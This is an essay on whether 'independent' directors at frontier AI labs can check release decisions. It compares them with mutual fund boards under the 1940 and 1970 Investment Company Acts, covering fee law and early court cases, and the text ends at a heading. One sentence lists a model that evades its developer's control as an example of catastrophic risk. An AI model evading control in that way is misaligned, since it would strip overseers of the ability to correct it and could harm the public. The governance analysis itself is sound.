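# Independent directors on frontier AI lab boards and the 1970 model of fund governance

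## What independent directors are for in a fund and in an AI lab

An independent director sits on a company's board but does not work for the people the board oversees and has no business tie to them close enough to sway a vote. For decades, American law has relied on such directors to oversee mutual funds. In 1970 Congress gave directors with no tie to the firm managing a fund a separate vote on that firm's contract. Some of the companies that build the most powerful AI models now also have directors they call independent, and expect them to help decide whether a model is safe enough to release. In both settings, a few people with no money at stake have to check a business that profits from a particular decision.

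Directors oversee a company, usually on behalf of the shareholders who elected them. They act together as a board, which typically appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions but leaves daily business to managers. Boards often give a specific task, such as checking the accounts, to a committee of a few directors.

### How a mutual fund works

A mutual fund pools money from many investors and buys stocks, bonds or other securities for them. Each investor owns shares in the fund and can sell them back to it on any business day at their current value. A fund typically has no employees in the traditional sense, according to *How US-Registered Investment Companies Operate and the Core Principles Underlying Their Regulation* (2025), a guide from the Investment Company Institute, the industry's trade association. An outside firm, the adviser, employs the people who choose the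 investments and often also keeps the books.

The adviser usually creates the fund too. It sets the fund up under state law, registers it with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, and puts in the first money, at least $100,000. It supplies the fund's officers and some of its directors, and it recruits the independent ones. The board that the adviser has put together then approves the contract under which the fund hires the adviser.

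The SEC staff's *Interpretive Matters Concerning Independent Directors of Investment Companies* (1999) traces the need for independent directors partly to this structure. An adviser wants to earn as much as it can for its own owners, but it also has a duty to act solely in the interests of the fund and its shareholders. Congress meant the directors to be "independent watchdogs" over that conflict.

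The conflict is clearest in the fee, which advisers charge each year as a percentage of the fund's assets. A $10 billion fund that charges 0.6% pays its adviser $60 million a year out of the shareholders' money. If the board bargains the rate down to 0.5%, the shareholders keep $10 million a year that would have gone to the adviser. If the adviser's work costs it $40 million either way, the cut halves its profit from $20 million to $10 million. An investor with $10,000 in the fund saves $10 a year. Hardly anyone would read a contract to save $10, so it makes sense to have somebody bargain for all the shareholders at once.

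The rate in the example is realistic for a fund whose managers pick stocks instead of tracking an index. Morningstar's *US Fund Fee Study 2026* (2026) put the average cost of such funds investing in American shares at 0.58% in 2025, weighted by fund size. Li (2026), in *Trends in the Expenses and Fees of Funds, 2025*, calculated 0.64% for actively managed equity funds, and 0.40% with index funds included. These averages also cover accounting, call centers and distribution, so the example somewhat overstates the adviser's fee by treating the whole 0.6% as payment for managing money. The fund in the example is also larger than the average actively managed equity fund in Li's data, which holds $2.8 billion.

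The fund's size matters because the adviser's fee grows with it, while the work mostly doesn't. If the $10 billion fund doubles, a 0.6% rate brings in $120 million, but studying the same companies should not take twice as many analysts. Shareholders must approve any increase in the rate, according to ICI's guide, but they don't have to approve keeping the same rate as the fund grows, so that review falls to the directors. Pan (2026), in *Recognizing the Important Role of Fund Boards*, describes an annual review in which directors examine the adviser's services, whether its fees are reasonable, and how the fund's results compare with its peers'. Pan runs the trade association, so this is the industry's own picture of a diligent board, and it doesn't show that boards bargain hard.

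Fund shareholders do have one other defense. They can leave, and each departure shrinks the assets on which the adviser earns its fee.

### What a frontier lab decides

A frontier AI lab is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, and Meta and xAI are others. Because lawmakers needed something easier to measure than that limit, California's SB 53 (text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains, or starts to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Computing power is only a rough measure of ability, and from 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definition.

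Here, a safety decision is a decision to train, test, use internally, release, delay or restrict a model because of the harm it might do. Examples include holding a model back for another month of testing, releasing it with certain requests blocked, and letting the company's engineers use a model that customers cannot. Choosing a launch date for marketing reasons is not a safety decision. SB 53 requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish how they review their risk assessments and safeguards before they release a model or use it extensively in-house.

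Many safety decisions concern smaller harms, but some can involve very large ones, which makes the question of who decides more pressing. The California law sets the threshold for "catastrophic risk" at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Examples include a model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon and a model that evades its developer's control.

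### Who gains from an early release, and who bears the harm

Executives, employees and outside investors who own shares gain when a new model raises the company's value. Suppliers gain because a growing lab buys more computing. When Anthropic filed in October 2026 to go public, Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's total computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. A lab with commitments this large needs steady revenue, and a long delay to its best product would hurt it. Some of Anthropic's business partners also own part of the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares that belongs mainly to "strategic business partners", though these shares generally carry no votes.

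Investors know that safety can cost them money. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst advised prospective buyers to watch whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what the company earns from its most capable models. The analyst also listed the possible consequences of a safety failure for a lab, including lawsuits, tighter regulation and the loss of customers' trust. Shareholders therefore have some reason of their own to want caution.

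They would not bear most of the damage, however. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Chakravorti (2026) objected in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing treats such harms as possible costs to Anthropic and leaves out the harm its products could do to everyone else. Chakravorti grants that this is partly what a prospectus is for, and proposes a second document built around Chakravorti's own register of AI harms. But the point about who would be harmed doesn't depend on that register. Someone hurt in an attack that a model helped to plan may never have bought anything from the lab, and has no shares to sell in protest.

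An example with invented numbers shows how this differs from the fund. Suppose a month's delay loses a lab $1 billion in profit, and the extra testing lowers the chance of a $200 billion accident from 2% to 1%. The delay saves the public $2 billion on average (1% of $200 billion), which is more than the lost profit. The lab comes out ahead only if it expects to pay for more than half of the damage, which is unlikely if the damage exceeds what it could ever pay. If the testing lowers the chance only to 1.9%, the average saving drops to $200 million and the delay is not worthwhile, even before counting customers who would have benefited from the model sooner. Both sides in the fund can see the $10 million, whereas at the lab only the lost profit is fairly easy to estimate. The probabilities are guesses, and the company employs the people best placed to make them.

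The motives inside a lab are not purely financial. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports that the founders have committed to donate 80% of their wealth and that the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. Giving the money away weakens the personal motive but does not entirely remove the incentive to release models, because donated shares are also worth more when the price is higher.

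### Whose interests a director must serve

People have a conflict of interest when they must decide something for others and stand to gain from one of the answers. The law usually responds with a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act for someone else's benefit. For directors, it has two main parts. The duty of care requires the diligence that a sensible person would show in the same position. MFDF (2021), a forum for fund directors, explains to newcomers that the duty of loyalty requires them to put the fund and its shareholders ahead of themselves, the fund's management and its service providers.

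A fund's directors owe that duty to its shareholders, who are also the people who need protecting, because they lose when the fee is too high. In an ordinary company that builds AI, the directors owe it to the company and its shareholders, who are among those that gain from an early release. A director with no shares, no job at the company and no friends in management is independent of the managers, but doesn't represent the public by virtue of that independence alone. Such a director could conclude in good faith that loyalty favors an early release.

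OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a legal form that partly addresses this. Directors of these for-profit companies must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. Anthropic has committed itself to building and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the sale of Twitter to explain to the Associated Press how such companies differ from ordinary corporations. He said Elon Musk offered so much more than Twitter seemed to be worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong person to police a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the effect on the forum as well as the price.

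But an instruction to "balance" doesn't specify how much revenue a director should give up for a given gain in safety. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told the Associated Press that the real test will come if and when the public benefit becomes costly.

### The four conditions

Even a director with the right duty may be unable to stop anything. Independent oversight has four conditions: freedom from the conflict of interest, the power to make binding decisions, adequate information and accountability. A board that meets three of them can still fail because it lacks the fourth.

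A director is free of the conflict if they gain nothing from the decision they are reviewing. Shares and salaries are the obvious ties, but the SEC staff's 1999 guidance also covers less obvious ones. For example, a fund director may run another company whose board includes the chief executive of the fund's adviser. The staff thought such a director might be an "interested person", the legal term for someone whose ties rule out independence, because the adviser's chief executive could vote on the director's pay. A lab director whose own firm sells chips to the lab might be a comparable case.

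A director who is free of all such ties can still be powerless. If a board can only recommend delaying a model's release, managers can release it anyway. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a committee of its nonprofit board, can require safeguards or halt a release. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake, can elect a majority of the company's directors. Formal power may still be hard to use. Fund directors can refuse to renew the adviser's contract, but IDC, a council of fund directors, advises replacing an adviser only as a last resort, as in a case of fraud, because shareholders chose the fund for its adviser. Directors also have little power if the managers they supervise can remove them. The SEC staff knew of several instances in which independent directors had clashed with fund managers and been replaced by management's nominees.

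Directors with real power can still use it badly if they don't know what is going on. The SEC observed in 2004, when explaining new governance rules, that an adviser can often dominate a fund's board because it has a monopoly on information about the fund and frequently controls the agenda. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, found a similar weakness at OpenAI. The board relied on internal groups to learn about dangerous capabilities, and the chief executive controlled the membership of those groups, so the person the board was supposed to check could influence what it learned. OpenAI's structure has changed since then, but the problem is general, because outsiders can't easily find out which tests a model failed or which tests nobody ran. Pan describes a partial remedy used in funds, where the officer in charge of legal compliance reports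 directly to the board and the independent directors approve that officer's pay.

Directors who are free, powerful and well informed may still be lazy, timid or wrong, so someone must be able to hold them accountable. The SEC has brought enforcement actions against independent fund directors who failed in their legal obligations, and private litigants have disputed in court whether particular directors were independent. It is less clear who should hold a lab's directors accountable. Shareholders have an interest in the release, so directors who answer only to them may lose some of the freedom that the first condition requires, and the people who would bear the harm have no vote on who the directors are. Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report periodically on how it has served those its conduct affects, but Chakravorti found that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort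 more than results.

Suppose an AI lab has a model ready, the test results are ambiguous, a rival is about to release its own model, and waiting a month would cost $1 billion. Could directors the lab calls independent make it wait, and would the rules Congress wrote for fund boards help them?

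## 1940 to 1970: what Congress required of fund boards

Congress wrote the rules for fund boards in two stages. In 1940, when the main worry was looting by insiders, it required funds to have some directors from outside the adviser. By the mid-1960s looting was rare, the funds were about 85 times larger, and critics complained that the outside directors did little to hold down the adviser's fee. Congress argued over that complaint from 1967 until December 1970. It then gave the directors a stronger vote and, because the SEC did not trust that vote alone to hold down fees, let shareholders sue the adviser.

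### The 40% rule and its gaps

In the 1930s, the SEC found that insiders had taken interest-free loans from their funds, sold the funds stock that nobody else would buy, and in some cases embezzled from them (Nutt, 1971, *A Study of Mutual Fund Independent Directors*). In the Investment Company Act of 1940, Congress therefore banned most loans and sales of property between a fund and its insiders unless the SEC approved the deal first.

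Congress regulated fees more lightly. The adviser needed a written contract, which the shareholders had to approve at the start. After that, either the shareholders or the board, including a majority of its "unaffiliated" directors, had to approve renewals each year. The SEC's counsel, David Schenker, told the Senate that "a few elementary safeguards" would be enough in this area.

The Investment Company Act of 1940 required at least 40% of a fund's directors to be unaffiliated, meaning they could not be officers or employees of the fund or affiliates of its adviser. The first version of the bill would have required a majority. Goldberg (1978), in *Disinterested Directors, Independent Directors and the Investment Company Act of 1940*, quotes Schenker's explanation of the change. The argument against a majority was that people who buy a fund are choosing its manager, and a majority of outsiders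 could overrule that manager. Schenker accepted this but still wanted some check on management, which led to the 40% requirement. Goldberg, a former SEC lawyer, infers that Congress expected these directors to play only a limited role, especially since it banned so many transactions whether or not they approved.

A director could also count as "unaffiliated" despite close ties to the adviser. An affiliated person was, roughly, an officer, director, partner or employee of the adviser, someone who held 5% or more of its voting stock, or someone under its control. The SEC's *Administration and Enforcement of the Investment Company Act*, a chapter of its 1966 report to Congress, notes that a director could therefore own 4.99% of the adviser and still be unaffiliated. A close relative of the adviser's executives could also qualify, as could someone who did a lot of business with the adviser.

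The ban on people under the adviser's control might have caught some of them, but the Act presumed that individuals were not controlled by anyone else, and courts were slow to find otherwise. In 1963 a federal court in Colorado accepted a group of directors as unaffiliated although one or another of them owned 4% of the adviser, did printing work for the fund, or sold insurance to both. A Delaware court did much the same in 1964, in a case where one director was a partner in a brokerage firm that had once advised the fund and still earned substantial commissions from its trades.

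### What advisers charged

Fund assets grew from about $450 million at the end of 1940 to $38.2 billion in mid-1966. By then, 19 funds were each larger than the whole industry had been in 1940. These figures come from the SEC's *Background, Scope, and Summary* (1966), which opens the same report to Congress. The SEC thought that competent people ran most funds diligently and that the 1940 Act had largely ended the old abuses, but it was concerned about the price investors paid.

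In 1958 the SEC asked the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School to study the fund industry. The Wharton researchers reported in 1962 that, as of 1960, about four in five fee rates were flat, meaning they did not fall as a fund grew. Most were close to 0.50% of assets a year. Advisers that also managed money for other clients generally charged those clients less for portfolios of similar size, and made more profit on the funds. The researchers recommended no legislation, and the SEC spent the next four years checking their conclusions against its own sample of 33 investment companies.

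It found that the rate had hardly moved. Among 57 funds with outside advisers and more than $100 million in assets, the median fee in 1965 was 0.48%. Other large investors paid far less. The SEC's *Implications of Investment Company Growth* (1966) describes a $128.8 million stock fund that New York's savings banks had set up for themselves. The banks owned both the fund and its adviser, so they had no reason to overcharge themselves. Their fund paid 0.15%, which included safekeeping of the securities, a service most funds bought separately. Time's *Investment Mutual Troubles* reports that managers of pension plans received only 0.06% to 0.07%.

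These comparisons are imperfect. A pension plan does not have thousands of small shareholders to write to, and a bank that manages one may also profit from holding its cash. Someone who starts a mutual fund takes the risk that few people will buy it. The SEC accepted that such differences explained part of the gap. The few funds that employed their own managers are a better comparison, because they had the same kinds of shareholders and filed the same reports. The larger funds with outside advisers had almost double the expenses of in-house funds of similar size.

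Running a fund in-house took few people. The SEC reported in *The Management Function and Its Cost* (1966) that 59 employees ran two Massachusetts funds with combined assets of about $3 billion. An outside adviser charging the customary annual fee of 0.50% of assets would have collected about $15 million a year for the same work.

Advisers' financial accounts supported the suspicion that their fees were well above costs. The SEC averaged the results of ten large firms over the years between 1961 and 1965 for which each had data. The median pre-tax profit margin was 50.7% on advising funds and 8.7% on selling their shares, and four of the ten lost money on selling. A firm could afford such losses because every dollar its salesmen brought in raised the advisory fee. To some extent, then, existing shareholders were paying to recruit new ones, whether or not they benefited from a bigger fund.

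### Why outside directors did not bargain

A buyer normally gets a lower price by being willing to go elsewhere. The SEC found that advisers seldom, if ever, competed for one another's funds. When a fund did change advisers, it was usually because the old adviser had sold its business, and the new contract seldom lowered the rate. Unaffiliated directors who disliked a fee were rarely free, in practice, to end a long relationship over it.

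The independent directors were also poorly equipped to argue with the adviser. According to Goldberg's summary of the SEC's description, they worked part-time, had no staff of their own and usually no lawyer of their own, and got most of their information from the adviser's employees. The Wharton researchers had already concluded that these directors "may be of restricted value" as representatives of the shareholders.

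Shareholders could accept or reject the contract that management proposed, but they could not choose another adviser or write in a lower fee. Rejecting the contract might leave the fund with no lawful manager. The fee was also easy to overlook when the stock market was rising, because someone with $5,000 in a fund paid only about $25 a year.

Between 1959 and 1966, shareholders brought more than 50 lawsuits over the fees of 18 advisory firms. Most ended in settlements that reduced future fees, but judges gave the plaintiffs little help. If shareholders or unaffiliated directors had approved a contract, state law generally required the plaintiff to prove that the fee was a "waste" of the fund's assets. In *Saxe v. Brady*, decided in Delaware in 1962, the plaintiffs had to show that nobody of ordinary sound business judgment would have thought the adviser's services were worth the fee.

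The directors' vote therefore had a perverse effect, because even a board too weak to bargain over the fee could approve it and make it harder to challenge in court. An adviser sued over its fee was better off with outside directors who had approved it than with no outside directors.

Fees came down at some of the larger funds, but the SEC attributed most of the cuts to the Wharton report and the lawsuits rather than to the boards. The cuts were also modest. The SEC had before-and-after figures for six advisers, and by the end of 1965 nearly all of them were collecting more in total fees than before they lowered their rates, because their funds had grown.

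A minority of the Senate Banking Committee defended the boards in 1968, arguing that the SEC had judged the directors weak because they almost always renewed the adviser's contract. The senators wrote that a board with a satisfactory adviser ought to renew as a matter of course. They were right that a string of renewals proves little, but it is harder to explain why so many independent boards, overseeing funds that had grown at different speeds, all judged roughly 0.50% to be the right fee.

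### From a reasonable fee to a fiduciary duty

The SEC proposed that Congress require every fee to be "reasonable". Judges would compare each fee with what pension plans, insurers and other large investors paid, and consider the quality of the service and any side benefits to the adviser. Shareholders and the SEC could both sue. The directors' approval would not affect the test, because the SEC wanted to get rid of the waste standard.

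The SEC had considered two alternatives. It thought that forcing funds to hire their own managers was too sweeping, and that relying on better disclosure, shareholder votes and stronger unaffiliated directors to control fees was "wholly unrealistic". It wanted to tighten the definition of an outside director, and it called disinterested representation an important protection for investors. But it said in the same chapter that such directors could not deal effectively with fees, brokerage or sales charges under the existing Act, and that shareholders needed other remedies for these.

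Bills based on these proposals reached Congress in May 1967. The Investment Company Institute led the industry's opposition, objecting mainly that judges would become rate setters, like the commissions that fix the price of electricity. David Silver, the institute's general counsel, said that courts had tried rate-making in the nineteenth century and could not handle it. Others in Congress argued that competition between investments, shareholder voting and the existing directors already protected investors, and that fees were falling anyway.

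The SEC replied that advisers could still make a profit, but could not charge more than they would have got in a real negotiation with a customer free to leave. The 1940 Act already applied a fairness test when insiders sold property to a fund, and the SEC saw no reason to treat the sale of services differently.

In 1968 the Senate committee tried to compromise with the industry. Its bill kept the word "reasonable" but required judges to give the directors' decision "substantial weight". To discourage nuisance suits, it allowed a shareholder to sue only after the SEC had declined to do so or had let six months pass. According to Nutt, this increased the opposition, because the industry thought the bill moved the power to set rates from the courts to the SEC. The committee's minority feared that directors would settle on whatever fee the SEC's staff would accept.

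The same minority, which opposed the reasonable-fee test, proposed an alternative. Outsiders would make up 60% of every board, the law would expressly charge them with protecting shareholders, and shareholders could sue them for approving an excessive fee. Congress did not adopt the proposal, so the common belief that the 1970 law required an independent majority is mistaken.

The 1968 bill passed the Senate and died in a House committee. *The Investment Company Amendments Act of 1970* (Manges, 1973) describes the negotiations that followed. The industry proposed regulating itself through a new association. The SEC refused, partly because it thought the association would shield advisers from shareholders' lawsuits. The two sides then agreed that Congress would declare that an adviser has a fiduciary duty to the fund when it accepts a fee, instead of requiring the fee to be reasonable.

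The two sides disagreed about what the new wording meant. The SEC told Congress that it would test whether fees were reasonable even more effectively than the SEC's own proposal. Silver thought a plaintiff would have to prove more, because a court would have to "try the advisor, not the fee" and find that somebody had behaved badly. Goldberg sided with the SEC on the substance, since a fiduciary who lets a client pay an unreasonable charge has presumably failed in the duty. Because the phrase was ambiguous, both sides could support the bill, and the judges who heard the first cases were left to decide what it meant.

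A late House change to the bill would have helped the advisers by requiring plaintiffs to prove their case by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard than in most civil suits. The conference between the two chambers dropped the requirement, and the bill became law on December 14, 1970.

### Who counts as independent: section 2(a)(19)

In the *Investment Company Amendments Act of 1970*, Congress replaced the old test of affiliation with a broader one for the make-up of the board, the vote on the adviser's contract and the choice of auditor. A director who fails it is an "interested person". Section 2(a)(19) lists the ties that disqualify:

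- being an affiliated person of the fund, its adviser or its underwriter (the firm that distributes the fund's shares), for example as an officer, an employee or the owner of 5% of the voting stock
- belonging to the immediate family of such a person, which covers parents, children, siblings and spouses, the spouses of parents and children, and step and adoptive relatives
- knowingly having any financial interest in securities of the adviser, the underwriter or a company that controls either, or holding such securities as someone's trustee, executor or guardian
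- having acted as lawyer to the fund, the adviser or the underwriter at any time since the start of the last two fiscal years, or being a partner or employee of someone who did
- being a registered securities broker or dealer, or an affiliated person of one
- having had, over the same two years, a business or professional relationship that the SEC formally finds to be material, whether with the fund, its adviser or underwriter, the chief executive of any of these, or another fund under the same adviser

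The rule on stock changed the most. Before 1970 an independent director could own 4.99% of the adviser, and afterwards could not own a single share. Congress still expressly allowed independent directors to own shares in the fund itself. A director who owns fund shares pays part of the adviser's fee and so has a reason to want it lower, while one who owns stock in the adviser receives part of that fee. Serving on the fund's board does not by itself make a director an interested person, since otherwise no director could qualify as independent.

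Some of the ties disqualify people who may have no conflict. Manges cites a 1971 letter in which SEC staff treated a director as interested because he was an officer and 25% owner of a company with a brokerage subsidiary, even though the subsidiary did no business with the fund. The SEC could grant exemptions in such cases.

Deciding whether a business relationship disqualifies a director takes more judgment. The committees that wrote the law explained that a relationship is material if it might tend to impair the director's independence. An ordinary customer of the adviser's brokerage arm would normally still count as independent, because the customer is paying the adviser rather than being paid by it. The SEC can disqualify a director on this ground only by issuing an order, which takes effect at least 60 days later and does not undo votes the director has already cast.

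Manges notes that under the old law fund managers could nominate personal friends who would reliably vote with them. Congress then disqualified immediate family and small shareholders, but a friend with no business or family tie could still qualify as independent, and the adviser could still suggest the candidates.

### How many, and what they vote on: sections 10(a) and 15(c)

Section 10(a) still allowed insiders to fill up to 60% of the board, but Congress now counted every interested person as an insider. A fund that had relied on the brother of its adviser's chief executive to meet the 40% minimum for outsiders had until December 1971 to find someone else.

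Section 15(c) governs a fund's contract with its adviser. Under the original 1940 Act, a fund could bypass its unaffiliated directors by asking shareholders to renew the contract instead. Since Congress changed the law in 1970, a majority of the non-interested directors must approve the contract's terms and every renewal, regardless of what the shareholders or the other directors think.

The independent directors must also vote in person, at a meeting called for the purpose. The SEC had found that directors at some funds commonly approved contracts without attending a meeting. In early 1971 it ruled out voting by telephone, by proxy or over closed-circuit television.

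On a board of ten, section 10(a) requires at least four non-interested directors. If the board has six insiders and four non-interested directors, a majority of the four, meaning three, must approve the contract. If all six insiders but only two of the four vote for it, the contract fails with eight votes out of ten. If one of the four misses the meeting, the other three must all agree. A board of five needs at least two non-interested directors, and if it has only two, both must approve, so either can block the contract alone.

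This is little more than a power to refuse. The four cannot hire a rival adviser over the objections of the six. The whole board or the shareholders can cancel a contract at any time, without penalty and on no more than 60 days' notice, but the six can also outvote the four in a board vote to cancel. The four can withhold their approval when the contract comes up for renewal, which happens every year after the first two, and see whether the adviser offers a better price. If neither side gives way, the fund has no one who may lawfully manage its money. The SEC had pointed out the same problem with shareholders' votes in 1966, and Congress did not solve it.

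Congress did more to ensure that directors were informed. Section 15(c) legally requires directors to request and evaluate whatever "may reasonably be necessary to evaluate the terms" of the adviser's contract, and requires the adviser to supply it. Manges expected that an adviser who supplied only the minimum would struggle to justify a substantial fee. Nutt thought these two duties might matter more than the new right to sue, although they had received far less attention in the debates. The final text is vaguer than the SEC's first draft, which would have required the adviser to provide a specific breakdown of the fee.

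The 1970 Act did not require a majority of a fund's directors to be independent. It required a majority of the non-interested directors to approve the contract, and on the board of ten that majority is three people.

Since 1940, however, section 10(b) has required a majority of the board to be free of ties to the fund's underwriter if any director, officer or employee of the fund has such ties. At most funds the underwriter was the adviser or a close affiliate, so the rule could in effect require a majority independent of the adviser. Such a fund could not have used the six-to-four board in the example. In 1970 Congress made the rule stricter by applying the interested-person test to the underwriter. The rule still applied only to funds with a connected underwriter, and the SEC did not try to require majorities more widely until decades later.

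Section 10(d) relaxes the board requirement for certain funds that charge investors nothing to buy shares, which need only one director who is independent of the adviser. Goldberg traces this exception to the 1940 hearings, where a partner in the investment firm Scudder, Stevens & Clark said the firm had set up funds to pool accounts too small to manage separately, and that each fund already had one outside director.

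### Suing over the fee: section 36(b)

Under section 36(b), an adviser owes the fund a fiduciary duty regarding the payments the adviser receives for its services. The SEC or any shareholder may sue in federal court for a breach. A shareholder sues on behalf of the fund, so any money recovered goes to the fund.

Only someone who received the money can be a defendant in this kind of suit, which in practice means the adviser or an affiliate that took part of the payment. Including affiliates prevents an adviser from hiding an excessive fee by sending it through another company. A non-interested director who approved the fee but received none of it cannot be sued this way. The SEC can sue directors under a separate clause, section 36(a), for a breach of fiduciary duty "involving personal misconduct", and a court can bar them from serving. The House committee said that a director who abandoned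 the job could fall under that clause in an appropriate case.

The plaintiff has to prove the breach but not personal misconduct. This was an improvement on the old law, which required the SEC to prove "gross misconduct or gross abuse of trust". Before 1970 the SEC could seek only an order stopping the adviser from acting, which Manges thought may have looked too harsh for a firm merely charging the industry's usual fee.

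Damages cannot exceed the actual loss or the amount the defendant received, and they cannot reach back more than one year before the suit began. The SEC had asked for two years. If a court finds that the adviser to the $10 billion fund in the earlier example, which pays 0.6%, could properly have taken no more than 0.5%, the overcharge is $10 million a year. If that went on for five years before anyone sued, the fund has lost $50 million but can recover only the last $10 million, plus any overcharge during the case. An adviser who expects such a lawsuit may therefore have to repay some of an excessive fee, but nothing beyond it.

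The hardest question was how much weight judges should give the directors' approval. The SEC had wanted them to give it none, and advisers had wanted something close to the waste standard. Congress told judges to give it whatever consideration "is deemed appropriate under all the circumstances". The Senate committee added that a responsible decision by the directors was "not to be ignored" and said it did not intend to transfer the management of funds to the courts.

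Manges concluded that a reasonable decision by the board would carry substantial weight. Goldberg read the same clause as a sign that Congress remained skeptical of directors. The wording permits either reading, but it ends the automatic protection that a board's approval used to give. A judge could now ask how the directors had reached their decision. Manges lists this among the factors in the legislative history, along with the quality of the adviser's service, the fees of comparable funds, the adviser's other income from the fund, and whether the fund had shared in the savings from its own growth. Section 15(c) also helps, because a board that requested and studied the right figures has evidence to show the judge.

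The compromise did not completely escape the charge of rate regulation. In the example, a court that awards $10 million has decided that a 0.5% fee was acceptable and a 0.6% fee was not, which is close to setting a price after the fact. But no official sets or approves fees in advance, and the judge acts only if somebody sues and proves that the adviser failed in its duty. The industry's objection was strongest against the first bills, under which only the size of the fee mattered, not the board's view of it.

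### Sales charges and the missing fee cap

Besides the adviser's fee, most investors paid a sales charge, or "load", when they bought shares, usually 8.5% of the purchase price. On a $1,000 purchase, $85 went to the sellers and $915 into the fund, so the charge was 9.3% of the amount invested. In 1966 the SEC asked Congress to limit the charge to 5%.

Congress left limits on sales loads to rulemaking rather than setting a maximum itself. Under the amended section 22(b), an association of securities dealers could write rules against an "excessive" load, as long as the rules allowed reasonable pay for salespeople and reasonable charges for investors. The SEC could change those rules or write its own, generally after 18 months. The new fiduciary duty in section 36(b) did not apply to sales loads, so shareholders could not use it to challenge them.

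Congress was stricter with plans that sold fund shares in monthly installments, because sellers often took much of their charge from the early payments. Buyers could cancel within 45 days of receiving a notice of the charges and get back the value of their account plus everything deducted from their payments. For the first 18 months, they could cancel and get back the value of their account plus any sales charges above 15% of what they had paid. A buyer who had paid in $1,000 and lost $400 of it to sales charges would receive $250 plus the value of the account. A company could avoid the 18-month refund by limiting its sales charge to 9% of total payments and spreading it more evenly, but it then had to keep management fees within any reasonable limit the SEC might set.

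The 1970 Act set no general cap on the fees mutual funds paid their advisers. It limited fees to 1% of assets a year, twice the usual fee, only for funds that used the exception in section 10(d) to have just one independent director. The limit was one of eight conditions for using that exception. Any other fund could pay more than 1% if its shareholders and its non-interested directors approved and no court found a breach of duty.

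## 1971 to 2026: how courts judged fund directors' fee approvals

In 1970 Congress told judges to give a board's approval of the adviser's fee whatever weight the circumstances deserved. The Supreme Court did not settle until 2010 how much weight that was. Its answer drew on ideas from two earlier cases about stockbrokers' commissions, in which advisers lost because they had not properly informed their independent directors.

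### Moses v. Burgin: what an adviser must tell the directors

In the 1960s the stock exchanges fixed the commission on each share traded, with no discount for large orders. The commission on an order for 10,000 shares was a hundred times that on an order for 100, although the larger order was hardly more work for the broker. Brokers who wanted a fund's business would have accepted much less. Exchange rules stopped them from refunding cash to the fund, but they could give part of the commission, sometimes as much as 75%, to another broker the adviser chose.

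People in the business called this payment a "give-up". Advisers often used give-ups to reward brokers who sold the fund's shares, so the fund's commissions helped pay for growth that raised the adviser's fee.

Rose Moses, a shareholder in Fidelity Fund, sued in 1967, and Judge Aldrich (1971) described her complaint in *Moses v. Burgin* for the federal appeals court in Boston. The fund's adviser owned Crosby, the company that distributed the fund's shares. Moses argued that brokers could have sent their give-ups to Crosby and that the adviser could then have cut its fee by the same amount, a method known as recapture. She also alleged that the adviser had kept the possibility of recapture from the unaffiliated directors, although SEC staff had suggested it as early as 1965.

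The trial judge thought the adviser had told the directors enough, but the appeals court reversed in June 1971. The fund's charter required it to sell new shares at their full net asset value, and Aldrich reasoned that rewarding those who sold the shares with money the fund could have recovered broke this rule. He concluded that the directors had no right to forgo recapture if it was freely available.

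In Aldrich, the court also held that an adviser must give the unaffiliated directors full information wherever its interests might conflict with the fund's. These directors may know little about brokerage, so the communication has to be "effective". As Nutt read the opinion, an adviser can't just mention a problem and wait for questions. The court held the adviser and the affiliated directors liable for gross misconduct, the standard in force before the 1970 Act. It excused the unaffiliated directors, who had nothing to gain personally and were entitled to rely on the adviser to tell them about a new problem.

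Within two weeks of the decision, Wachtell Lipton's *Moses v. Burgin Fiduciary Duties of Mutual Fund Management* (1971) advised the firm's clients that directors should consider recapture fully and document that they had full information when they decided.

The federal appeals court in New York went further four years later. In *Rosalind Fogel and Gerald Fogel v. George A. Chestnutt, Jr., et al*, Judge Friendly (1975) considered a fund that sold its shares to the public without a distributor like Crosby. Every director had received the SEC's 346-page report of 1966, which discussed recapture. But the adviser's general counsel, who owned 16% of the adviser, had told them the passage "didn't apply to us". He had not asked the SEC, and there was no evidence that he had asked the dealers' association whose members could receive give-ups. The association's lawyer later testified that it would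 probably have let the adviser join.

The adviser argued that even a fully informed board could reasonably have decided against recapture. Friendly rejected this defense because, once a lawsuit has begun, a court can have little confidence in what directors say about how they would have voted. The adviser should at least have investigated the possibilities with an open mind and presented the results to the independent directors. Better still, it should have given them a lawyer with no stake in the answer. Friendly wrote that if the directors had then refused recapture, "we would have a different case".

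The Second Circuit heard such a case in *Susan Tannenbaum v. Robert G. Zeller et al* (1977). The independent directors had considered recapture with the facts in front of them and rejected it, and the judges accepted that decision as a reasonable business judgment.

### Burks v. Lasker: watchdogs who can end a lawsuit

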